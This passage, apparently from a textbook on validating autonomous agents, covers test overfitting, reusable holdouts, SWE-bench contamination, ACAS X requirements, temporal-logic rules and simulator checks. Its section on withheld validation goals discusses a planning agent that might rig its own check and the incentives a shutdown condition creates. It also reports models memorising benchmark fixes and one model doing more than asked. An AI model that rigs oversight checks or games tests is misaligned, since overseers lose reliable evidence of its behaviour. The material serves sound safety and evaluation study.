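Such a rise is more plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be easy to shape. But training on a bad test can also lower the share, as when a penalty for admitting mistakes affects honest models most. The cost of each training run also matters, since a developer who can afford only one may have to accept a model that fails. The post argues that training on a test can help, but it offers no measurements to show that it usually does.

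### How repeated use wears a test out

A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it, if developers let its results influence what they try next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. It is harder to correct for than the optimiser's curse among a fixed list of candidates, because the list now depends on earlier test results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who seems careful but works with pure noise. The analyst has 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 kept apart for testing, called the holdout set. Each case has 10,000 random measurements and a label, +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. No classifier can predict such labels with a true accuracy above 50%.

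The analyst computes how strongly each measurement correlates with the label, and checks the result on the holdout set as a precaution. The analyst keeps a measurement only if its correlations in the training and holdout sets have the same sign and both exceed one standard deviation, 0.01, in magnitude. The analyst then adds up 500 of the remaining measurements, multiplying each by the sign of its correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. This classifier is right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set.

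A short calculation explains the figure. By luck alone, 32% of the 10,000 measurements pass the threshold in the training set, and 16% of those also pass it in the same direction in the holdout set, which leaves about 500. Their average correlation in the holdout set is 0.01525, because the analyst discarded the lower ones. In a holdout case, the sum of the 500 measurements is therefore shifted towards the correct label by an average of 500 × 0.01525, or about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. The sum has the correct sign with probability Φ(7.6 / 22.4), which is 63%. In fresh data the average shift is zero, so the accuracy is 50%.

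The holdout set would have given an unbiased estimate if the analyst had chosen the measurements using the training set alone. As a precaution, the analyst also checked them against the holdout set, which biased the estimate. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of re-dividing or resampling the same data, would not have solved the problem.

If developers fix k models before looking at any results, the largest error they should expect on n test cases grows roughly as √(log k / n). When each model can depend on earlier results, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In the formula, k replaces log k, so for a thousand models the value is 1,000 instead of about 7. This is the theoretical worst case, in which someone exploits the results as fully as possible, and ordinary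 developers usually do less harm.

Dwork and colleagues propose a **reusable holdout**, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, the program stops answering questions.

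With a threshold of 0.04, the program prevented overfitting in the experiment with pure noise, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements were related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee is impressive only for very large holdout sets. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for two simpler methods. Suppose a developer wants to measure the accuracy of T models, all to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. If the developer fixes all the models in advance, one test set of ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²) cases is enough. If each model can depend on earlier results and gets a fresh test set, the developer needs T times as many cases in total.

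For 100 models, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, a developer needs about 1,700 cases if the models are fixed in advance, or 166,000 in total if each model gets a fresh set. With a budget of ten, the main theorem on the reusable holdout requires about 55 million cases for the same guarantee. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 cases and settings that the proof doesn't cover. A developer who needs a guarantee for 100 models would still do better to collect fresh cases.

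A simpler way to limit feedback is to report only a pass or a fail. Ten such answers can form 1,024 (2¹⁰) different sequences, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different choices for the eleventh agent. If any bad agent chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, the chance that the eleventh agent passes by luck is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. But if the test reports a score with 10,000 possible values, ten answers can form 10⁴⁰ sequences, and the same calculation gives no useful limit on that chance.

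The risk of a lucky pass is even lower for a developer who stops at the first pass. Such a developer reaches the tenth attempt only after nine failures, so the chances for each attempt can be added together. If each is at most one in a million, the total over ten attempts is at most ten in a million. Rejecting whole models therefore does little damage to a test. This calculation assumes that the developer learns only whether each model passed or failed, so it doesn't cover an engineer who sees which cases failed and learns much more about the test.

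*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) applies the same idea to developers who seek approval for successive changes to a machine learning algorithm. Its approval procedures report coarse results and represent the developer's possible choices as a tree, so they can account for every path. In the paper's experiments, the procedures protected against overfitting and approved more of the acceptable changes than existing methods.

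### When the answers get into the training data

A public test can also lose its independence when its questions and answers end up in models' training data. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects that became a standard test for coding agents after its release in August 2024. An agent has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that will check the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes some precautions against cheating, such as cutting off network access and deleting the project's later history, which contains the human fix. These precautions don't help if the model has already seen the fix in training.

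OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's identification number alone.

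The tests themselves were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the problem statement never mentioned, such as a particular function name. About 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, which had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

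A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Close to that limit, gains increasingly reflect memorization. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the project added only in a later version.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It need not have memorized them, because some had weak tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

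### Practical choices and their costs

The most basic precaution is to use one test to tune the agent and another to decide whether to accept it. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, did this in its competitions. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the organisers ran every detector on a test set during each round, but only the best ones on a separate holdout set. Checking afterwards how far the detectors had overfitted took a great deal of computing, because it meant running many more combinations of detectors and models.

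Splitting the data also makes both results noisier. If a team has 10,000 recorded encounters and the true collision rate is 2%, keeping half of them for acceptance raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.14 to 0.20 percentage points. Separate cases are also not enough if both tests miss the same failures, because an agent that has learned to satisfy one will often satisfy the other. Developers can check for this by training an agent against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at spotting misbehaviour. Some safety researchers would train on almost none of their measures, use a few to guide development, and reserve the best for detecting problems. The drawback is that the best measures then don't directly improve the agent.

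The surest remedy for a test set that developers have used too often is to collect new cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises developers to consult a test set as rarely as possible, because once it has leaked information to them, it can never strictly be a true test set again. They can still use it for tuning. New cases are easy to get from a simulator, but every case then contains the simulator's errors. They are harder to get when experts have to write tasks and grade the answers, or when the cases are patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) that a field test of software for reading medical images may be impractical for a rare disease, because it would need too many patients.

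Limiting feedback from the test allows more of its cases to be reused but makes failures harder to fix. An engineer who learns only that a collision avoidance system failed can't find out why, and withholding details of a simulated collision that could help prevent real ones would be hard to defend. A reasonable compromise is to release the details, move those cases to the tuning set, and replace them in the test set before the redesigned agent returns for acceptance testing.

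A log of attempts takes little effort to keep, but it is useful only if it is complete. Someone has to decide whether an abandoned training run or an informal trial counts as an attempt, and developers have a reason to leave out embarrassing ones. Writing down the plan in advance makes omissions easier to spot. For some software that analyses medical images, US rules require a detailed description of prespecified test methods and datasets, and the FDA recommends that makers ask it to review their protocols before the studies begin. This takes time, and a team that discovers a mistake in its plan halfway through has to justify changing it.

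Independent testers can protect the test cases, limit the feedback and keep the log. In the 1980s the Space Shuttle programme had a separate group that tested the flight software as a sceptical customer would. The programme treated any error found at that stage as very serious and investigated its cause, but this happened only about six times. Independent testers cost money, need access to an unreleased product and usually know it less well than its makers do. A maker can also undermine their independence by consulting three testers and publishing only the most favourable report, which brings back the selection gap.

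### Holding back part of the goal

The same idea can apply to the goal that makers give a planning agent. One proposal is to describe the desired outcome in more ways than should be necessary and divide the descriptions into two groups. The planner searches for a plan that achieves the first group, called the **target goal**. The makers withhold the second group, called the **validation goal**, and use it only to check the finished plan.

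Suppose an agent's target goal is to put a cup of hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. The validation goal might be that the kitchen is undamaged, there was little noise, and the plan roughly resembles how people normally make coffee. A plan that meets these conditions without having been optimised for them is probably sensible. If a plan fails to meet them, the developers have evidence that the target goal left something out, and they should stop and find out what.

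Makers could defeat the scheme by rewriting the target goal after every failure until some plan passes, which would amount to training on the validation goal. They could also reject good plans. A condition like "little noise" is harmless if the user wants quiet, but "looks like the normal way" may only describe what the user expects. A planner is often useful because it finds solutions nobody expected, and checking for the normal way would reject those along with bad plans.

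A more serious problem arises when the planner has information about the check, because it may then look for a way around it. To address this, the proposal gives the planner a conditional goal of pursuing the target if it is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. The planner determines which case applies by working out whether a plan made purely for the target would pass validation. It should then have no more reason to rig the check than a patient has to falsify a medical test that will determine their treatment.

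Critics reply that a patient wants an accurate result in order to get well. An agent would value an accurate check only if its makers had already given it the conditional goal, and giving agents the right goals is the original problem. Another argument concerns an agent that prefers plan A to plan B and can rank every pair of outcomes consistently. Such an agent can't rank shutting down equal to both plans. If it prefers A to shutting down, it has a reason to help A pass the check, and if it prefers shutting down to B, it has a reason to make B fail.

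The proposal's defence is that the condition concerns a fact about the target goal, which the agent should treat like a fact about the past that it can investigate but not change. By the proposal's own account, building this belief into an advanced agent could be very difficult. As a fallback, the makers could give shutting down the higher value, so that an agent that did rig the check would rig it towards shutting itself down. All of this requires an agent whose goals and model of the world its makers can read and edit, which is not yet possible for large neural networks.

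## Stating the intended behaviour, the operating conditions and the pass marks

A collision avoidance system should keep aircraft apart without bothering the crew, but that goal is too vague to test. Validators have to specify exactly what they are testing, in which situations, what they will measure in each run, and which result counts as a pass.

### What is under test

The **system under test** is the agent together with the tools, settings, sensors and people it will work with in service. For ACAS X, that means the tracker that estimates where other aircraft are, the table of advisories, the cockpit display and the pilots who respond to it.

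For a language-model agent, the operating conditions include the software around the model, which can change the result a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the agent gets no rules and no stated goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026: 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on an adapted one. The standard set-up is the same for every company's model and lets the model select which notes to carry forward. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, the adapted set-up uses features designed by the model's provider that preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard set-up and 97.5% on an adapted one.

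Companies and testers disagree about which score is right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued for such features. According to The Decoder, the official set-up had discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and the model had scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

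Both positions are reasonable, because people use the scores for different purposes. Someone choosing between models needs the same set-up for each, while someone validating a product needs the set-up its customers will use. On the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, beating Astra. If the product handles the model's memory in some third way, neither published score applies to it, and if the makers change the memory settings after the test, they need to test the system again.

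Whether a component counts as part of the system or part of the environment matters less than whether the test covers it. An overview of safety testing from Stanford AI Lab counts sensor noise as a disturbance from the environment, along with the weather and other road users. A team could just as well treat a noisy sensor as part of the system, provided the test includes the noise.

### The operating conditions

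A failure probability means little without a statement of which situations it covers and how common each one is. In *Policy Validation*, runs of the toy collision problem start 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with an altitude difference of up to 200 metres and a vertical rate of up to 10 metres per second, all values being equally likely. (The printed text appears to swap the two ranges, which would allow vertical rates of up to 200 metres per second.) *Policy Validation* reports 3 collisions in 10,000 of these runs under the optimal policy. When runs started 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, the same policy had 246 collisions in 50,000 runs, roughly sixteen times the rate.

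Different requirements may also need different test conditions. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) measured the safety of ACAS X on millions of simulated encounters, drawn from a model of US airspace based on nine months of radar recordings. They measured how often it would disturb ordinary traffic by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts around busy airports. Near-collisions would not have been useful for this second test, because an alert in a near-collision is rarely a nuisance.

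The real encounters also show how much operating conditions depend on location. About half of the recorded alerts came from aircraft intentionally passing 500 feet apart vertically while their pilots kept clear of each other by sight. This procedure is common in the United States and rare elsewhere, so avoiding alerts during it is a requirement that matters a lot to American crews but very little to most others.

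### Turning a run into a number

A **trajectory metric** turns one complete run into one number. In the toy problem, it could be the vertical gap when the aircraft meet, the number of advisory changes, or simply 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The usual summary for a policy π is the expectation, or average, of the metric over the trajectories τ that the policy produces in the operating conditions:

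f(π) = E[ f_traj(τ) ]

If the metric is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this expectation is the collision probability. Some metrics are sums over time steps, such as the number of advisory changes. For these, if there aren't too many states, dynamic programming can compute the expectation from every starting state without simulation.

An average can look good even when some runs go badly wrong. Suppose a team runs two policies 100 times each. Policy A ends with a gap of 130 metres in 97 runs and 10 metres in the other three. Policy B ends with a gap of 90 metres in 50 runs and 130 metres in the other 50.

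| Summary of the vertical gap | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 126 m | 110 m |
| Standard deviation | 20 m | 20 m |
| Fifth-lowest of 100 runs | 130 m | 90 m |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 58 m | 90 m |
| Collisions (gap under 50 m) | 3 | 0 |

Policy A has the better mean gap and the better fifth-lowest gap, and both policies have the same standard deviation, yet only A has collisions. The standard deviation is a poor guide here because unusually large and unusually small gaps both raise it. The mean of the worst 5% ranks the policies correctly, but at 58 metres it still looks like a safe gap.

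Even the mean of the worst 5% of runs is useless for detecting much rarer failures. If one run in a million ended at 10 metres and the rest at 130, that mean would fall by only about 2 millimetres. Validators of aircraft systems therefore need to count failures directly. Averaging the worst runs makes more sense for something like an investment policy, where every run ends in a gain or a loss and the moderately bad ones matter too.

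### Rules about time

Suppose the agent's aircraft starts above the intruder, sinks through the intruder's altitude eight seconds before they meet, and passes 60 metres below. The final gap is acceptable, but the aircraft might have collided if the descent had slowed at the wrong moment. A metric based only on the final gap can't distinguish this run from a comfortable one.

**Temporal logic** is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One version, signal temporal logic, applies to quantities that vary over time. It has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), each of which can be limited to a time window. In slides on testing automated vehicles, Toyota Research Institute of North America gives the example F[2.4, 3.2](x > a), which means x must exceed a at some moment between 2.4 and 3.2 seconds.

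Let h(t) be the altitude difference in metres, t seconds into a 40-second run of the toy problem. A rule that would catch the late crossing is

G[30, 40] ( |h| ≥ 50 )

In words, the gap must stay at 50 metres or more throughout the last ten seconds. A run either keeps this rule or breaks it, but it's also useful to know by how much. The **robustness** of a run measures that margin, and for this rule it is

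ρ = the smallest value of |h(t)| − 50 for t from 30 to 40

In the run of the hand-written policy described earlier, the gap is 80 metres with ten seconds left and then grows to 130, so the robustness is 30 metres. In the late crossing, the gap shrinks to zero, so the robustness is −50 metres. Robustness is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when it violates the rule.

The margin for "always" is the smallest margin in its window, and the margin for "eventually" is the largest. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" reverses the sign. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B". One of the Toyota slides applies these definitions to a rule that a signal which passes −10 must reach 10 within two units of time. Two signals keep the rule, one with a robustness of 5 and the other with 0.5, so a much smaller disturbance could make the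 second one break it. A search for failures can use robustness to move towards signals that are closer to breaking the rule, even before it has found a failure.

When a rule mixes units, its robustness value can depend on which units the team chooses. Suppose a rule also limits the vertical rate to 10 metres per second, and an aircraft keeps 30 metres more than the minimum gap while flying 4 metres per second below the maximum rate. The robustness is 4, the smaller of the two margins. If the team measured the rate in feet per minute, it would be 30. The team has to put the quantities on a common scale first, and choosing that scale is a judgement about which margins matter.

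The hardest part of writing a rule is often stating the exceptions. The Toyota slides point out that "never crash" isn't a sufficient requirement for a car and include the question "unless what?", since another driver may cause the crash. Similarly, in the toy example, an aircraft that starts level with the intruder and only ten seconds away has too little time to open the gap, so every possible policy would fail a rule against all collisions.

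Stanford AI Lab cites one attempt to state such exceptions for driving, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. It expresses common-sense rules, such as not running into the car in front and giving right of way instead of taking it, as mathematical statements about what a vehicle may do in a given situation. The exceptions can also be too broad. A rule that excused every crash caused by another driver would excuse a car that had plenty of time to brake and didn't.

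### What ACAS X had to achieve

Holland and colleagues sorted the main metrics for ACAS X into three groups. The main safety metric is the **risk ratio**, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In their tests, TCAS had a risk ratio of 3.6%, so for every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, 36 would happen with TCAS.

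Some of those 36 are unresolved cases, which would have happened anyway and which TCAS fails to prevent, and the rest are induced cases, which happen only because TCAS intervened. The analysts report the two separately and usually pay more attention to the induced ones. Two systems could have the same risk ratio even if one caused none of its near-collisions and the other caused all of them, and few pilots would consider those systems equally good.

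Operational suitability concerns how much the system disturbs normal traffic. The main metric is how often it issues alerts in encounters that are not dangerous. Another metric counts disruptive alerts, judged by how far the advised vertical rate is from the current one. For example, telling a level aircraft to climb is more disruptive than telling it to stay level.

Pilot acceptability covers alerts that crews find confusing or hard to trust. Reversals and crossings should both be rare. A reversal is an instruction to climb after an instruction to descend, or the other way round. A crossing takes the aircraft through the intruder's altitude. This may be the safest course, but pilots are reluctant to descend towards an aircraft below them. The analysts also looked at the timing, length and sequence of alerts.

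Some of these requirements began with a problem that analysts noticed in a single encounter. They reviewed encounters by hand, especially those where ACAS X and TCAS behaved very differently. When they found undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms and had a program search for it in all the encounters. This takes a lot of work, but it can turn a complaint such as "that alert came at a strange moment" into a rate that the team can measure and limit.

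To pass, ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every metric. This is a relative pass mark, because it compares the agent with something else. An agent that takes over human work could be compared with people. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An absolute pass mark sets a fixed value, such as a collision probability below 0.1%.

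A relative mark is less sensitive to errors in the test environment than an absolute one. The optimal toy policy has a collision rate of 0.03% from 40 seconds out and 0.49% from 20, so it would pass an absolute mark of 0.1% in the first set of conditions and fail it in the second. Two systems that fly through the same encounters, as competing tunings do, share most of the environment's errors, so the comparison between them may still hold. It can fail when an error affects one system more than the other. For instance, if the simulated pilots respond faster than real ones, the system that alerts later will look better than it should.

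Relative marks also can't be used when there is no predecessor, and they let a new agent pass by being slightly better than a bad one. The requirement to match TCAS on every metric rules out some sensible trade-offs, since a system that halved the collision risk but reversed its advice slightly more often would fail. If a new system were exactly as good as the old one on ten unrelated metrics, random variation would put it ahead on all ten only about once in a thousand tests. So the new system has to be clearly better, or the team has to decide in advance how large a shortfall it will tolerate.

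### Trading one measure against another

Many objectives conflict. More alerts can prevent more collisions, but they also disturb more crews. A **trade analysis** shows how much of one objective a designer must give up to get more of another.

In the toy problem, the designer can vary the penalty for an advisory change, compute the optimal policy for each penalty, and measure the collision probability and the number of changes. The figures below are invented but follow the usual pattern.

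| Policy | Advisory changes per run | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for a penalty of 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.90% |
| Optimal for a penalty of 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.30% |
| Hand-written rule | 0.6 | 0.50% |
| Optimal for a penalty of 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.10% |
| Optimal for a penalty of 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.09% |

A policy is **dominated** if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Here the policy for a penalty of 0.01 dominates the hand-written rule, so the designer can discard the rule regardless of how much collisions matter relative to alerts. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto optimal, and they form the Pareto curve on a plot of the two metrics. *Policy Validation* draws such curves for the toy problem, and dynamic programming still outperforms the hand-written rule when the rule's thresholds vary.

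Varying the penalty alone can miss good compromises. A policy with 0.8 changes and a collision probability of 0.25% would be Pareto optimal in this example, but no penalty would select it, because one of its two neighbours always has a better total. Designers have to vary other parameters as well to find such policies.

A pass mark narrows the choice further. If a predecessor had 1.2 changes per run and a collision probability of 0.4%, only the policies for penalties of 0.01 and 0.001 would match it on both. Choosing between those two requires a value judgement, which the designer has to get from the people the system will affect.

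One way to get that judgement is to ask people to choose between pairs of results. Suppose a panel of pilots prefers 1.1 changes per run and a 0.10% collision probability to 0.5 changes and 0.30%. They accept 0.6 extra changes to remove 0.2 percentage points of risk, so they treat one collision as at least as bad as 300 changes (0.6/0.002). If they then decline another 0.5 changes to cut the probability from 0.10% to 0.09%, they treat a collision as no worse than 5,000 changes (0.5/0.0001). These choices put the penalty for each change between 0.0002 and about 0.0033. The toy's original penalty of 0.01 is well above that range.

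Getting reliable answers is harder than doing the arithmetic. Few people have a firm view on the difference between 0.10% and 0.09%, and the same person may answer differently when asked about collisions per million flights instead. Passengers, pilots and airlines may also want different things, and the calculation doesn't determine whose answers should count.

The ACAS X team focused more on behaviour than on numbers. It used a flight simulator in which people could fly with different versions of the logic and see whether the alerts came at a good time and lasted long enough. According to Holland and colleagues, after each full assessment the team listed where performance was deficient, defined the behaviour it wanted instead, ranked these changes and gave them to the people adjusting the costs. A ranking shows what to work on first but not how much of one thing to give up for another. The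 rule about matching TCAS partly made up for this by limiting how far any metric could worsen.

### Learning requirements from good runs

Requirements are harder to write for language-model agents, which often have many acceptable ways to reach a goal. Mirto and colleagues give "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately" as examples of goals that are incomplete, depend on context and play out over time. A test that requires one exact sequence of steps would reject good runs, while a test that checks only the end result would accept runs that skipped something essential.

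Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, propose learning the essential steps from two to ten runs known to be correct. In their main example, an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen has to open the code editor VS Code and search for some text. A loading screen appears in only some of the correct runs.

The method represents each run as a chain of screenshots linked by the agent's actions, and merges the chains into one graph. A program compares the images to decide whether two screenshots show the same state, and asks a language model about doubtful cases. For example, a different error message means a different state, but a different font may not. The program then looks for states that every path from the start to a successful end passes through. In compiler theory, such states **dominate** the end state, a sense unrelated to dominated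 policies in a trade analysis. In the example, they are the start menu, the launch, the main window, the search dialog and the results. The program excludes the loading screen because it did not appear in some successful runs.

A new run passes if it contains the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state, whatever else happens in between. This pass mark is absolute and is usually set at 100% of the essential states.

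Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 28 runs with an editor extension they had built for the purpose. They learned the requirements from three passing runs, and the method then classified the other 25 correctly, 11 as passes and 14 as failures. It was worse at finding the cause of a failure, recognising 8 of 11 faults in the software and only 1 of 3 mistakes by the agent. They report that the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate, but no whole number of runs out of 25 gives that percentage, so the comparison is hard to interpret. All the software faults came from one artificial cause, the missing extension.

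Three examples may be too few to show what is optional. If a loading screen appears in 80% of good runs, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that it appears in all three examples. The method would then treat it as essential and reject one good run in five. With ten examples, the chance falls to 11%.

A larger problem is that the method learns only what must happen. Because it allows extra steps, an agent could delete a user's files along the way and still pass, as long as it reached every essential state. Rules about what the agent must never do have to come from another source.

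### When the agent passes and users reject it

A requirement can be precise and measurable but still wrong. Stanford AI Lab lists missing requirements among the things testing can reveal, but a test based only on the written requirements may never reveal a missing one. A better sign of a wrong or missing requirement is that people don't want to use an agent even though it passes its tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of this. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than it was asked to do. Mowshowitz reports that feedback on the model was mostly negative, though this is one commentator's reading and a survey of users might find something different. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the release that the company had more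 work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

Adding a metric for the missing quality may not solve the problem. Astra also scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned". The score and that judgment could both be accurate, since an agent can ask permission properly in an insurance task and misread what someone wants in a coding task.

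Validators can learn more from the individual runs that users rejected than from the overall complaint. If those runs score badly on an existing metric but still pass, the pass mark is too low or the metric has too little weight. If they score well on every metric, the list is missing a metric. Early on, for example, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive climbs and descents, which a count of all alerts could not have revealed. The requirements may also be sound, but the users work in conditions that the test left out.

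## Building a test environment and checking that it resembles operation

Validation results depend on how closely the evaluation model resembles operation. The planning model is unsuitable for evaluation because the optimiser fitted the policy to that model's errors, and a test in the same model would repeat them.

### Why the evaluation model can hold more detail

The planning model for ACAS X is simple largely because dynamic programming has to compute a value for every state. If designers divide each of five variables into 20 steps, the table has 3.2 million states, and a sixth variable would make it 64 million. Katz and colleagues describe how the designers kept the number down. The logic for vertical advisories represents horizontal motion only by the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The intruder's acceleration is random and averages zero. The pilot's delay follows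 a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding each second. The table then needs to record only whether the pilot has responded, not how long the advisory has been on display.

Giving simulated pilots a fixed chance of responding each second is convenient but not very realistic. If the chance is 20% per second, the average delay is five seconds, but 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten.

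A simulation computes only the states that a run passes through, so extra variables add much less computation than they would if it had to compute every possible state. An evaluation model can therefore follow both aircraft in three dimensions, let the intruder level off or turn, include sensor errors and use delays measured from real crews. The added detail, including any about pilots, helps only if it is based on data rather than guesses.

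### An airspace encounter model

Collision avoidance systems need an **encounter model**, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft come close to each other. To build the models used to test ACAS X, analysts searched nine months of US radar tracks for encounters, reduced each one to variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a distribution to those variables.

The distribution has to preserve the links between variables. Suppose half of all encounters happen at low altitude, where 20% of aircraft are fast, and half at high altitude, where 90% are fast. Low, fast encounters then make up 10% of the total. A model that drew altitude and speed independently would raise their share to 27.5%, so validators would test them nearly three times as often as they occur in operation.

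A **Bayesian network** stores such links as a diagram, with arrows running into each variable from the variables it depends on, its "parents". The probability of a complete starting state is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A program can learn both the arrows and the probabilities from the radar data. Encounter models often use two of these networks. The first gives the probabilities of the two aircraft's starting states. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities of each variable's next value, given the current values of the variables. To generate an encounter, a program draws a starting state from the first network and then applies the second at each time step. In the trajectory formula given earlier, the first network supplies b(s₁), and the second supplies the part of each transition that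 does not depend on the agent.

Air traffic controllers' instructions make the flight paths of two aircraft depend on each other, so modellers generate both paths jointly for aircraft in contact with a controller. For aircraft that fly by sight without coordination, they generate each path separately and then combine the two.

Some important assumptions are unrelated to radar, such as the share of intruders that carry collision avoidance equipment. Katz and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both carried it and both crews followed its instructions. A validator who gets this share wrong could misjudge how much the system reduces risk by a factor of several, even with perfect flight paths.

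Radar records also describe past traffic, so builders of models for new kinds of aircraft may have too little data and have to rely on experts. Near mid-air collisions are rare, so a model fitted mostly to ordinary encounters has to extrapolate to the dangerous ones.

### How people check a simulator

The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) treats the check as a comparison between the simulator's prediction of a chosen quantity and a real-world measurement of it. The two should agree within a tolerance that depends on how the simulator will be used. For example, a simulator that overstates every collision rate by 50% might be accurate enough for choosing between two designs but not for certifying one.

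Predictions are easy to check against reality when measurements are plentiful, as they are for the next day's temperature. In one comparison for a town in Oklahoma, 90% of actual temperatures fell within 6°F of the official forecast. For a rule that predicted the same temperature as the day before, the margin was 14°F.

It is harder when the prediction goes beyond the data. In the Council's example, experimenters drop bowling balls, baseballs and basketballs from a 60-metre tower and want to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. Their model includes gravity and air resistance, and they pretend to know only that gravity is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared and that the friction coefficient is between 0.2 and 2. They use the measured drops to rule out most combinations of the two values, a step called **calibration**. Running the model with the remaining combinations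 gives a range of times for the softball.

That range accounts for doubt about the two numbers but not about the formula, which may describe air resistance badly for a softball's surface or for speeds that no ball reached in the experiment. The Council called this kind of error **model discrepancy** and said that how much to widen the range for such extrapolations was an open question. A cautious modeller would trust the model only for the three tested balls, dropped from 60 metres or less.

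Aircraft simulators are also used to model situations beyond the data used to check them. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update and check its simulators. For safety, such flights keep the aircraft well apart, so they provide no data on near-collisions like those simulated.

### Do simulated successes carry over to real robots?

Robot arms are convenient for studying how closely a test environment resembles operation, because researchers can run the same policy in simulation and in reality, and a failure usually does nothing worse than drop an object. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies for a cheap arm that moves household objects, for example by placing one object between two others. Four were neural networks trained on simulated demonstrations. In the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the control code and left the grasping to one of those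 networks, Galaxea 0.5. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the view of the camera above the real table.

| Policy | Simulated successes, of 45 | Real successes, of 45 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 (84%) | 29 (64%) | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 (67%) | 24 (53%) | 13 |
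| GR00T N1.7 | 25 (56%) | 11 (24%) | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 (49%) | 8 (18%) | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 (24%) | 7 (16%) | 9 |

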